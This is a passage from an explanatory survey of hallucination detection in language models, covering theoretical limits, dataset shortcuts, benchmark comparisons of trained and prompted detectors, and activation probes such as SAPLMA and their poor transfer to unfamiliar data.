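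Under the theorem, a filter could still catch some hallucinations. The theorem gives a minimum hallucination rate, and a model can hallucinate much more often than that. For example, it might state a guess to which it assigns a low probability, and a filter with access to the model's probabilities could catch it.

The bound also depends on calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid hallucinations entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator, and otherwise replying "I don't know". Such a system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so δ is large and the bound guarantees no minimum error rate. Training after pretraining also tends to make models less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining guessing on benchmarks that reward it.

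Facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every hallucination. Most country capitals appear many times, so the lower bound on hallucinations about them is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, because authors publicize their work, but models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data. A better-built filter could catch errors like these without new information.

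### Detection with true and false examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector usually cannot succeed if it learns only from true statements, but always can if it also receives false statements labelled as false. This theorem seems to support training on false claims.

The abstract set-up has an infinite numbered list of possible statements and a list of candidate worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of these worlds is the real one, but the detector isn't told which. At each step the detector receives a true statement, and it eventually receives every true statement. It can also check whether the language model can output a given statement. After each step it gives a verdict on whether the model's possible outputs include anything false. It succeeds "in the limit"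 if its verdict is correct from some step onwards.

Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector exists for a collection of worlds if and only if a learner could work out the real world from the same stream of true statements. Mark Gold studied this learning problem, called language identification, in 1967. In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition a collection must meet for the problem to be solvable, and few collections meet it.

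The proof shows that identifying the real world and detecting false outputs each make the other possible. A learner that has identified the real world can check the model's outputs against it one at a time. A learner with a working detector can identify the real world by giving the detector each candidate world as though it were a language model's output. The learner discards a candidate if it lacks a statement already known to be true, or if the detector flags it as containing falsehoods. Eventually, the first candidate to pass both tests is the real world.

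A small example shows why true statements may not be enough. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one candidate world, they are all true. In each of the others, only the statements up to some number are true. The language model can output every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where they are all true.

Suppose the stream begins by repeating statement 1. If that were the only true statement, the detector would eventually have to report that the model hallucinates. Once it does, the stream adds statement 2 and repeats both statements until the detector does so again. The stream then adds statement 3 and continues this way forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector wrongly reports hallucination infinitely many times.

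Detection is possible for some collections of candidate worlds. If the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the smallest number in the stream so far will eventually identify the right one. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as an example where detection is impossible, but the error does not affect their theorem.

In the second version of the problem, the stream contains every possible statement, each correctly labelled true or false. A simple detector now exists for every collection. It keeps the statements labelled false and classifies the model as hallucinating if the model can output any of them, and as not hallucinating otherwise.

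This detector is a blocklist, and it works only because the list grows until it includes every false statement the model could make. It never infers from the labelled statements that an unlabelled one is false. Suppose it has received ten wrong birthdays for Kalai, and the only false statement the model can output is an eleventh. The detector will wrongly classify the model as not hallucinating until the label for the eleventh date arrives. The theorem guarantees that this happens after a finite number of steps but sets no limit on how many. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs.

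The verdict also covers everything the model could output, so a single wrong birthday is enough to settle it permanently. A filter has to judge whether the next answer is false, and it helps little to prove that the model sometimes makes things up, which the filter's operator already knew.

Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training with expert feedback, including labelled errors. The result does show that false examples can provide information that true ones cannot. If a statement has not yet appeared in a stream of true statements, it may be false, or it may be true and appear later. A label settles which, but only for that statement. The result gives no reason to expect that a finite sample of false statements will reveal which other statements are false.

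Real labels also contain mistakes, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how these affect detection. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied mistakes in a related problem with weaker labels. A learner receives pairs of statements and knows only that one statement in each pair is true and the other false. If the number of mistaken pairs can keep growing, however slowly, then any two candidate worlds can produce the same stream, and no learner can tell them apart even with unlimited data. This result may not carry over to statements that are labelled individually.

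### When false claims have something in common

Novel false claims often look different from true ones, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. They might be unusually specific, use stock phrases, or favour certain topics, and a classifier can learn such signs from examples. The recurring wrong date of 1 January was one such sign. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues avoids the issue by considering only plausible texts. It also assumes that errors are drawn evenly from all the possibilities, which is not true of real models.

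The objection holds where a model's errors differ in form from its true statements. It may weaken as models improve, because the better a model imitates true text, the fewer of these differences remain. Features that mark some false claims can also be common among true ones. For example, a filter that flagged every accusation of sexual misconduct would also flag accurate reports of convictions.

A classifier can also learn which subjects a model tends to get wrong, and this can produce impressive test results. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about famous people's birthdays, of which 50 are false, and 1,000 about obscure people's, of which 900 are false. A filter that flags every claim about an obscure person has these results:

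| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (obscure people) | 900 | 100 |
| Passed (famous people) | 50 | 950 |

The filter has a recall of 95%, a false alarm rate below 10%, and an AUROC of 0.93. Most of these people were not in its training data, so it does better than guessing on new false claims overall. But it would give the same score to all 365 dates for any one person. It blocks all 100 correct birthdays of obscure people and passes all 50 wrong birthdays of famous people.

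A filter that receives only the claim may still be able to judge how risky a question is. But if the fact is arbitrary and missing from its training data, the filter cannot tell the right answer from a wrong one that looks the same. Scoring true and false answers to the same questions, as the birthday calculation did, would expose this difference, but a test that mixes easy and hard subjects can hide it.

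### When one fact follows from another

Many facts can be inferred from others. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) notes that the earliest version of the seen-once bound, from 2024, covers only facts that cannot. When a rule connects facts, a filter can learn the rule and apply it to claims that were not in its training data.

Counting letters is the clearest case. DeepSeek-V3 gave the wrong number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A filter that spelled words out this way could catch a miscount in any word without needing examples of wrong counts.

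More often, a rule narrows the possible answers without identifying the correct one. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. A filter that compares initials would reject Claude's answer but accept the other two, along with any other made-up name with the right initials.

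One true fact can also help a filter reject many false birthdays. Suppose a filter has learned that Kalai's birthday is in autumn, taken here as the 91 days from September to November. It can then reject 274 of the 364 wrong dates, or 75%, including all three that DeepSeek-V3 gave, whereas ten false dates caught 2.7%. The filter still cannot separate the true date from the 90 wrong ones in the same months, so its AUROC for Kalai would be 0.88.

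Patterns that usually hold are less reliable than rules. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes hallucination as a by-product of generalization, because extending what one has learned to new cases can be reasonable, but in an open world nothing guarantees that the result is correct. A filter that generalizes from known facts can be wrong for the same reason, and the claims it gets wrong may be the ones that are true but surprising.

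### When the filter has more information than the model

A filter need not have the same gaps as the model it checks, because it may be trained on a larger collection of text that includes birthdays missing from the model's training data. Suppose that about 20% of the birthdays people ask about are missing from the model's training data and 10% are missing from the filter's, which includes everything in the model's. The filter could then recognize wrong answers for half of the people whose birthdays the model has to guess, but it would also have to guess for the other half.

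This objection is entirely correct for facts the filter has, but the filter is then relying on those true facts, and the false examples add almost nothing. Once the filter has a person's birthday, it can reject the other 364 dates whether or not anyone has ever stated them.

A neural network's limited memory also restricts how reliably it can reject false claims. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats a factual judgement as a membership test, in which a system stores a set of true facts in limited memory and should reject every other claim. If the system must accept all the stored facts and the possible false claims vastly outnumber them, it needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, where ε is the share of false claims that it wrongly accepts. Keeping that share to 1% takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and keeping it to 0.1% takes about 10. As the number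 of possible false claims grows without limit, so does the memory needed to reject all of them, unless the system also rejects every true fact.

Guo and Li also prove that when a model is trained in the usual way to estimate probabilities, the most efficient use of its limited memory gives some false claims the same high confidence as true ones. They tested this by training small models on random strings and by training Qwen3.5-2B, an open model from Alibaba, to recognize 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In the Qwen runs, separating real from false numbers took 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum, so the theory described the trade-off fairly well. If a false number and a real one have the same score, any threshold will either accept both or reject both.

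This limit applies to any filter that compares a final score with a threshold, even if several stages of checking produce the score, as long as all the facts have to fit in the system's own memory. A filter that can look facts up is not subject to it. For example, a table outside the network can hold any number of birthdays, and a filter with access to it can reject a wrong date that nobody has claimed before.

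## How text classifiers trained on hallucinations perform on unfamiliar data

Many hallucinations look different from true statements, although wrong birthdays do not, and others contradict a source text that the classifier also receives. A classifier trained on labelled examples might therefore catch new hallucinations, even on unfamiliar subjects. Researchers test this by training a classifier on one set of outputs and running it on another.

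### Training a classifier

Developers usually build a classifier by adding a final layer to an existing language model. This layer outputs the probability that a text is false. During training, software runs the classifier on each labelled example, compares the probability with the label, and slightly adjusts the classifier's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the developers stop changing the weights and use the classifier on new text.

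Developers train a classifier to look for conflicts between an answer and a source text by giving it the source, the question and the answer as one input. A classifier can also score each word separately, which lets a filter mark a false phrase in an otherwise correct answer.

RAGTruth is a widely used collection of training data for detectors that are given a source text. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it by having six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, answer everyday questions from web passages, summarize news articles, and describe restaurants and bars from business records. Annotators marked the hallucinated words in nearly 18,000 responses and found at least one hallucination in 43% of them. In one example, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks.

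A classifier trained on such labels also learns the rules used to assign them. RAGTruth counts a statement as a hallucination if the source does not support it, even if it is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a later collection of summaries, puts statements that are true but missing from the source in a separate category called "benign". A detector can therefore score lower on a new dataset because it applies the labeling rules of the old one.

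A bigger problem is that training favours any feature that predicts the labels, even if it is unrelated to truth. Such an unrelated feature is called a shortcut. For example, if people wrote all the true examples and a language model wrote all the false ones, a classifier could score almost perfectly by recognizing machine-written text. A filter built on it would block true answers from a language model, because they are machine-written too.

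### Judging claims without the evidence

An early example of a shortcut comes from FEVER, a 2018 fact-checking dataset that labels each claim by whether evidence from Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or does not settle it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a leading language model at the time, on the claims without the evidence. It still chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label.

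Much of this came from wording. People had written FEVER's false claims by altering other claims, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 88% of the uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims. BERT's training had included Wikipedia, so it might also have used facts from there. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier with random initial word representations, which contained no prior knowledge. It still reached 54.1%, compared with 57.3% with pretrained ones.

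They then built a test set in which a classifier could not judge a claim by its wording alone. One original pair had the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and a passage about his years at Plato's Academy there. They added the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and an invented passage in which he never went. Each passage supports one claim and refutes the other, so a classifier that ignores the passages gets exactly half of the four claim-passage combinations right.

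Three classifiers trained with evidence scored between 81% and 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, but only 56% to 59% on the new pairs. They had the evidence in both tests, so they had apparently relied heavily on the claims. Some of the drop may also have occurred because many of the new passages contradict real facts, which could mislead a classifier that had learned those facts. Giving less weight to the telltale phrases in training raised two classifiers' scores on the new pairs by just over three percentage points, but lowered their scores on the original data.

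Careful dataset construction can almost remove this bias. On *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later fact-checking dataset, a classifier shown only the claims was right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label.

### Shortcuts in hallucination data

Newer datasets can have the same flaw. MedHallu, a set of medical questions, pairs correct answers written by people with false ones written by a language model. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using only surface features of the text could tell the two apart with a score of 80% to 88%. They then had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers in its own style and create each false answer by making one small change, such as "with" to "without". On these matched pairs, this kind of classifier scored between 31% and 56%. A detector they had trained from DeBERTa, another language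 model, gave every answer the same label.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) checked six datasets for shortcuts using a simple score of how closely an answer's wording matched that of a reference answer. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT was asked to write the false answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.98. On RAGTruth and one other dataset, where models answered freely and their answers were labeled afterwards, it was about 0.50. A high score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize hallucinations that models produce without being asked to.

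Freely generated answers can contain shortcuts too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length often worked as well as more sophisticated detectors, because hallucinated answers tended to be longer. A filter that relied on length would also block long, correct answers.

### SHAM-Bench

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, October 2026) compared seven detection methods on 6,461 outputs from six existing datasets that people had labelled word by word. The tasks were answering questions with a source, answering them without one, describing structured data, writing biographies, summarizing and translating. When a task had no source text, Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve one, so that every detector had something to compare the output with.

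They measured the detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The *Titanic* filter, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, has an F1 of 0.67. Huang and Lane's main results use span F1, which counts words instead of claims. In the ultrasound answer, annotators marked 11 words, from "between" to "pictures". A detector that marked only "20 and 32 weeks" would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 36%, since it marked 4 of the 11 words. Its F1 would be 0.53, even though it had found the error.

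The table gives span F1 for five detectors on summaries and answers to questions. Two were trained on the RAGTruth dataset: the RAGTruth model, a version of Llama 2 that lists false phrases, and LettuceDetect, which scores each word. PsiloQA and FAVA were trained on other data. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given only written instructions.

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth questions | FaithBench summaries | Zhou summaries | FAVABench questions | Mu-SHROOM questions |
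|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.327 | 0.435 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.695 | 0.833 | 0.307 | 0.559 | 0.242 | 0.463 |
| PsiloQA | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.225 | 0.547 | 0.210 | 0.556 |
| FAVA | 0.761 | 0.695 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 0.235 | 0.463 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.541 | 0.603 | 0.387 | 0.514 | 0.260 | 0.642 |

The RAGTruth model scored 0.835 and 0.865 on new examples from its own dataset, but between 0.32 and 0.44 on the other four.

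Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring. Huang and Lane appear to calculate F1 for each output, give a full score when a detector flags nothing in an output without errors, and average the scores. About 70% of the summaries and answers in RAGTruth have no errors, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.7 on them if the test examples are typical. It would score 0.09 on the Zhou summaries, 91% of which contain hallucinations. FAVA's 0.761 on RAGTruth summaries is therefore less impressive than it looks, and GPT-5-mini's 0.541 is worse than flagging nothing.

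Comparing the RAGTruth model with GPT-5-mini on the same outputs partly accounts for differences in difficulty. On RAGTruth's own data, the RAGTruth model led by 0.29 on summaries and 0.26 on questions. It also led by 0.654 to 0.528 on business descriptions, where a detector that flagged nothing would score only about 0.3 because most of the descriptions contain errors. On the four other datasets, it led by 0.07 on FAVABench and trailed on the other three. Training clearly helped on familiar data, but most of the advantage did not carry over to the other datasets.

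Hallucinations appeared in 96% of the PsiloQA detector's training examples, and it flagged far too much text in data where they were rare. On biographies, its recall was 99% but its precision was 24%, about what it would get by flagging every word. It scored best on Mu-SHROOM and the Zhou summaries, where hallucinations are common.

*HalluScan* (2026) found a similar effect when it applied thresholds set on some subjects to others. Hallucinations occurred in 93% of its science samples but only 2.5% of its common-sense samples. Thresholds set on subjects with many hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such subjects, but 0.06 on common sense, where flagging every answer would give 0.05.

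GPT-5-mini's scores varied less across the six tasks than those of the trained detectors, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth model. The RAGTruth model had the higher average, 0.518 to 0.498, but two of the six tasks use only RAGTruth data. On the other four, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.46 and the RAGTruth model 0.40. When GPT-5-mini didn't reason before answering, its overall average fell from 0.498 to 0.425.

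These scores also make the detectors look worse at finding errors than they are. GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 75% of the phrases that annotators had labelled as hallucinated. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the phrases that GPT-5-mini missed. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to labelling errors, though nobody checked its classifications by hand. All five detectors in the table had higher averages when Huang and Lane scored whole sentences instead of words. On sentences, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.691, and the RAGTruth model and LettuceDetect each averaged 0.638. MiniCheck, which was trained on synthetic examples and classifies only whole sentences, averaged 0.632.

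### Agreement between detectors

Kulkarni and colleagues also found that a prompted model's scores varied less than a trained classifier's. Critic, the detector trained on dialogue that fell to about chance on HaluEval, averaged 0.67 over five labelled datasets. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 0.74 and never scored below 0.66.

The study, which used four datasets in all, also assessed 37 models with six types of measure. The measures agreed only weakly with one another and gave conflicting results on whether larger models hallucinate less. For example, Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which earned them low scores on a measure of similarity to the source but high scores from Critic and GPT-4.

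Agreement between measures could also be misleading. On two sets of dialogue data, two of the measures shared over 80% of their correct predictions, but only because both classified every response as a hallucination and most of the responses were. A majority vote among several detectors would not help if they all shared such a bias.

### Errors from newer models

A detector trained on RAGTruth has learned from the errors of 2023 models, but a filter has to check the output of models in use now. *FaithBench* offers a partial test, because its summaries come from ten later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Detectors were only about 50% accurate on these summaries. However, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) notes that FaithBench used articles on which detectors often disagreed, so detectors would probably do better on ordinary summaries from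 the same models.

The RAGTruth model's F1 of 0.323 on FaithBench has the same limitation, and GPT-5-mini scored only 0.387. The RAGTruth model also did poorly on the Zhou summaries, which come from systems older than today's language models. Its training data therefore suited neither older nor newer errors. But these datasets also differ in their articles, labelling rules and hallucination rates, so the results do not isolate the effect of the summarizing system's age.

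Tests that change the source of the errors have given mixed results. *CHORD* found that trained detectors fell to near chance on answers from another family of models, whereas *HalluPeer* (2026) found little change when a different model inserted the errors.

Detectors also meet unfamiliar data when newer models take on new kinds of work. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested detectors on answers from coding agents, models that read and edit software. An early version of LettuceDetect had a span F1 of 0.172. MiniCheck had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, the same scores it would get by flagging every answer if half contained hallucinations. A LettuceDetect model trained on a mixture that included this kind of data reached a span F1 of 0.602, so the coding errors were detectable, but the older detectors needed training on similar examples to find them.

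### A medical classifier that did transfer

CHECK, a system for detecting medical hallucinations, did far better on unfamiliar data. To build it, Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (*Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, 2025) put 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials to Llama 3.3. A second instance of the model labelled the answers by comparing them with a database of trial records. A classifier trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out answers and 0.96 on a different dataset about medical disorders.

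In CHECK, five language models process the answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and each assigns probabilities to what could come next. The classifier works from statistics on these probabilities instead of directly from the wording: how widely each model spreads them, how much probability it gave the word that actually came next, and how much the five models' predictions differ. These features can mean the same thing whether the answer concerns a cancer trial or a skin disease. They also draw on the medical knowledge in the five models, which gives the classifier far more information than the claim alone.

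The classifier may have scored 0.95 partly by recognizing which answers Llama gave when it had only a trial's title. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues trained the classifier on answers that Llama gave after receiving either a full summary of the trial or only its title. With a summary, 97% of the answers were factual and 0.3% were hallucinations, compared with 38% and 31% with only a title. If the training data kept those proportions, 99% of the hallucinations and 28% of the factual answers came from titles. A classifier that could only recognize title-based answers would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.85.

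That shortcut cannot explain the 0.96 on disorders, where GPT-4o wrote accurate paragraphs from reference texts and then falsified them while keeping their structure and style. But these false paragraphs may have been easy to detect. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues falsified answers in the same way for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and GPT-4o classified 96.2% of the true and false versions correctly when they simply asked it to. They trained separate classifiers for HealthBench, so their higher accuracy, up to 98.4%, is not evidence of transfer.

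Two other results do not depend on deliberate falsification. The same features gave an AUROC of 0.95 on multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Choosing the option that the classifier rated most likely to be true answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for the models' average predictions. In the clinical trials, people also reviewed 20 answers that the database could not settle: the ten that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinations and the ten it rated least likely. They agreed with the classifier on 19. These results are good evidence that the classifier learned something about real errors, although people reviewed only 20 extreme cases and all the tests were medical.

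Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that CHECK's classifier can miss a falsehood that the models learned from their training data. Three of the five models are versions of Llama and probably share many such errors. CHECK therefore also compares answers with its database and sends disagreements to a human reviewer.

### Why some detectors transfer and others fail

Some of the failures occur because the detector wasn't trained on a similar task. AlignScore, a detector trained to compare pieces of text, had a sentence-level F1 of only 0.290 on RAGTruth's business descriptions, where the source is a structured record. Huang and Lane think its training data probably included no such records. The RAGTruth model was trained on them and scored 0.752. But it was also trained on summaries and still did badly on those in FaithBench, so training on the same task is not enough if the errors or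 labelling rules differ.

How the false examples were made can matter even more. GPT-4o scored 96% on the falsified HealthBench conversations but about 60% on MedFabric when it had no source text. The second figure is a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers, which is roughly comparable to accuracy on balanced data. MedFabric is harder than a random sample of errors would be, because Kwok and colleagues kept only the false answers that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, chose over the true ones. Newer models may also have more medical knowledge. Still, the gap shows that a detector's score means little without a description of the falsehoods it was tested on.

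A detector can also score well on unfamiliar errors by relying on a shortcut. In another of Kwok and colleagues' tests, a DeBERTa detector trained on other kinds of medical hallucination kept an F1 of 0.91 on fabricated facts, while detectors built from two similar models fell to 0.33. DeBERTa also fell to 0.33 on MedFabric's pairs, where the true and false answers had the same style, so its score of 0.91 may have depended on style.

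A reliable reference helps a detector judge facts it does not know. GPT-4o's score on MedFabric rose from 60% to 91% when the model was given the right passage, but fell to 47% when it was given a wrong one. The detector also has to be able to use the reference. An off-the-shelf entailment classifier scored only 57% with the right passage, and the classifiers trained on FEVER had learned to judge many claims without using the evidence provided.

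## Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A detector that receives only text cannot tell whether a model retrieved a fact or made one up, because both can produce the same sentence. The model's internal activity, meaning the numbers passing through its layers, might still differ. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it probably had no stored date, and its activity may have differed from the activity behind a well-known date. If made-up birthdays, court cases and drug doses all produced the same pattern, a detector could learn it from a few thousand labelled answers and then catch made-up claims that nobody had labelled.

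### How a probe works

A probe looks for such a trace in the model's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which takes four steps to build and use:

1. Developers collect statements or answers and label each one true or false.
2. They run the language model on each text and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word. In Llama 3.3 70B, this gives 8,192 numbers.
3. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that false texts get high totals and true texts get low ones.
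4. A threshold on the total, or on a probability calculated from it, decides which texts to flag.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and training had produced the weights 0.8, −0.4 and 1.0 and the constant −1.5. The total would be 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. The usual formula for turning a total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), gives 0.73 here, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the text.

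*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, an influential early probe. SAPLMA passes the activations through three small layers of 256, 128 and 64 units before the final weighted sum, so it is not strictly linear. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell ran true and false statements through two Meta models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. Each model has 32 layers, and they trained a separate classifier on each of five layers, from the middle of the network to the end. They trained the classifiers on five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested them on a sixth.

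The average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model, with equal numbers of true and false statements. This was early evidence that a probe could work on subjects missing from its training data, although all the statements were of a similar kind.

Probes are also fast. When Li and colleagues timed detectors on batches of up to 100 answers from a small Llama model, SAPLMA took 4.6 seconds. Most methods that generate five more answers to each question took over seven minutes.

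### What early probes had learned

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that SAPLMA and another probing method failed "to generalize in very basic ways". Probes trained on plain statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", did not work on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They ran the tests on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

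In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) describe SAPLMA's accuracy on negated sentences as random. They suggest the probe had learned something like "true and contains no negation". If no training sentence contains a negation, that property and truth produce the same labels, so training on those labels doesn't favor truth over the other property.

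Later research made progress on the negation failure. *Truth is Universal* discusses it and reports a classifier that distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. But probes can also detect other properties instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed on these responses.

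The failures were worst when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona. If only the wrong answers come from a persona, a probe can do well by detecting the role-play. Few filters have to check a model playing a conspiracy theorist, but the result suggests these probes had learned to detect something other than truth.

### A rule that checks only the task

Dubanowska and colleagues found a similar problem in tests on RAGTruth, the dataset of summaries, answers to questions and business descriptions. They wrote a rule that flags every business description and passes everything else, without using the answer or the model's activations. On answers from Llama 2 7B, it did about as well as published detectors:

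| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Rule that flags business descriptions | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| SEP | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scoring single words or word pieces | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, scoring longer chunks | 0.746 |

SEP is a probe that estimates how much the meaning of a model's answers would vary if it answered the same question several times. ReDeEP compares how much the model attended to the source with how much its learned knowledge changed the output.

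The rule works because business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than outputs from the other two tasks. Hallucinations appeared in 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. One description included "free WiFi", although the source record lists the restaurant as having no WiFi.

Judging by the precision of detectors that flagged everything, 82%, 35% and 34% of the test answers in the three tasks were hallucinated. If the tasks were equally common, a rule that flagged every answer from the first task would catch 54% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 12% of the good ones. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its recall and the share of good answers it passes, so this rule would score (0.54 + 0.88)/2, or 0.71.

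A probe can learn this rule easily. The source for a business description is a record in JSON, a structured data format. A linear probe trained to recognize those prompts from the model's activations made no errors. A hallucination probe trained on all three tasks could therefore get most of its score by detecting JSON.

Testing the tasks separately removes this advantage. The version of ReDeEP that scored 0.73 overall scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and a worse-than-guessing 0.40 on business descriptions. A linear probe did somewhat better, scoring 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks and 0.80 on all three together. It apparently detected some signs of hallucination as well as the task, but much less than the combined score suggests.

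Even that signal did not carry over to other data. Dubanowska and colleagues took five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The change in data was not extreme, since RAGTruth also includes questions about passages.

Some of these scores may be too low. For several probes, the reported AUROC on RAGTruth equals the average recall for true and false answers, which suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues calculated it from yes-or-no verdicts. A probe that still ranked answers fairly well could then score about 0.5 because its threshold no longer suited the data. SAPLMA's score of 0.55 does not seem to have this problem.

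### Twenty-two methods on the same data

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B, using six datasets, and ran a few of the methods on eleven other models. Two methods scored 1.00 on HaluEval, but this means little because the researchers' separate text-similarity check scored 0.98 without using a model's activations. A probe the researchers designed scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers.

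On RAGTruth, 19 of the 21 results in their table are between 0.43 and 0.57, about what guessing would give, including SAPLMA's 0.46. They report that every method scored in this range, but the table has two exceptions: one probe at 0.39, and a classifier at 0.78 that measures how much the activations vary across ten answers.

Li and colleagues got much better results from SAPLMA on RAGTruth, with scores of 0.70 to 0.78 on four smaller models. This may be because their models wrote the answers themselves, which GPT-4o-mini then labelled. RAGTruth's human-labelled answers come from six models released in 2023. Llama 3.3 is not one of them, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu apparently recorded its activations while it processed text that other models had written. If a model's activity shows that it is guessing, that sign would appear in the model that wrote the answer.

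But Li and colleagues' higher scores are not clear evidence of success either. The scores are close to the 0.71 that the task rule achieved on Llama 2's answers, and Li and colleagues give only one score for all of RAGTruth. They also trained and tested SAPLMA on different parts of the same dataset, so the result does not measure transfer.

The best result in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison has the same limitation, because they trained the probes on 80% of HaluBench, a dataset of questions from several domains, and tested them on the rest. SAPLMA and their own probe both scored about 0.91 on Llama 3.3 and averaged 0.88 across all twelve models.

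Wording may also have contributed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report two scores for their text-similarity check on HaluBench, about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. They used the higher score to calculate how far their probe outperformed the check.

Their own transfer test gave much worse results. They trained their probe on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five, and most of the 30 scores were within 0.1 of chance. The best was 0.73, when the probe was trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. The worst was 0.31, from RAGTruth to HaluBench, so the probe gave the correct answer the higher hallucination score in 69% of pairs. Whatever it had learned to associate with hallucinations in RAGTruth was more common in HaluBench's correct answers than in its hallucinated ones.

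### Detectors that transfer better

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, also found that SAPLMA transfers badly. They trained it on one of six datasets, which covered subjects such as trivia, common sense and mathematics, and tested it on the other five. Its average AUROC was 0.57 to 0.58 on each of four models.

They then used the same probe in a different way, called SpikeScore. After the model answers a question, software continues the conversation with follow-up prompts until there are 20 answers, and SAPLMA scores each one. Deng and colleagues expected a model that starts with a hallucination to contradict itself more often later, which would make the scores jump. SpikeScore is the largest value of

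|*s*ₖ₊₁ − 2*s*ₖ + *s*ₖ₋₁|

where *s*ₖ is the score of answer *k*. Three successive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 give only 0.15.

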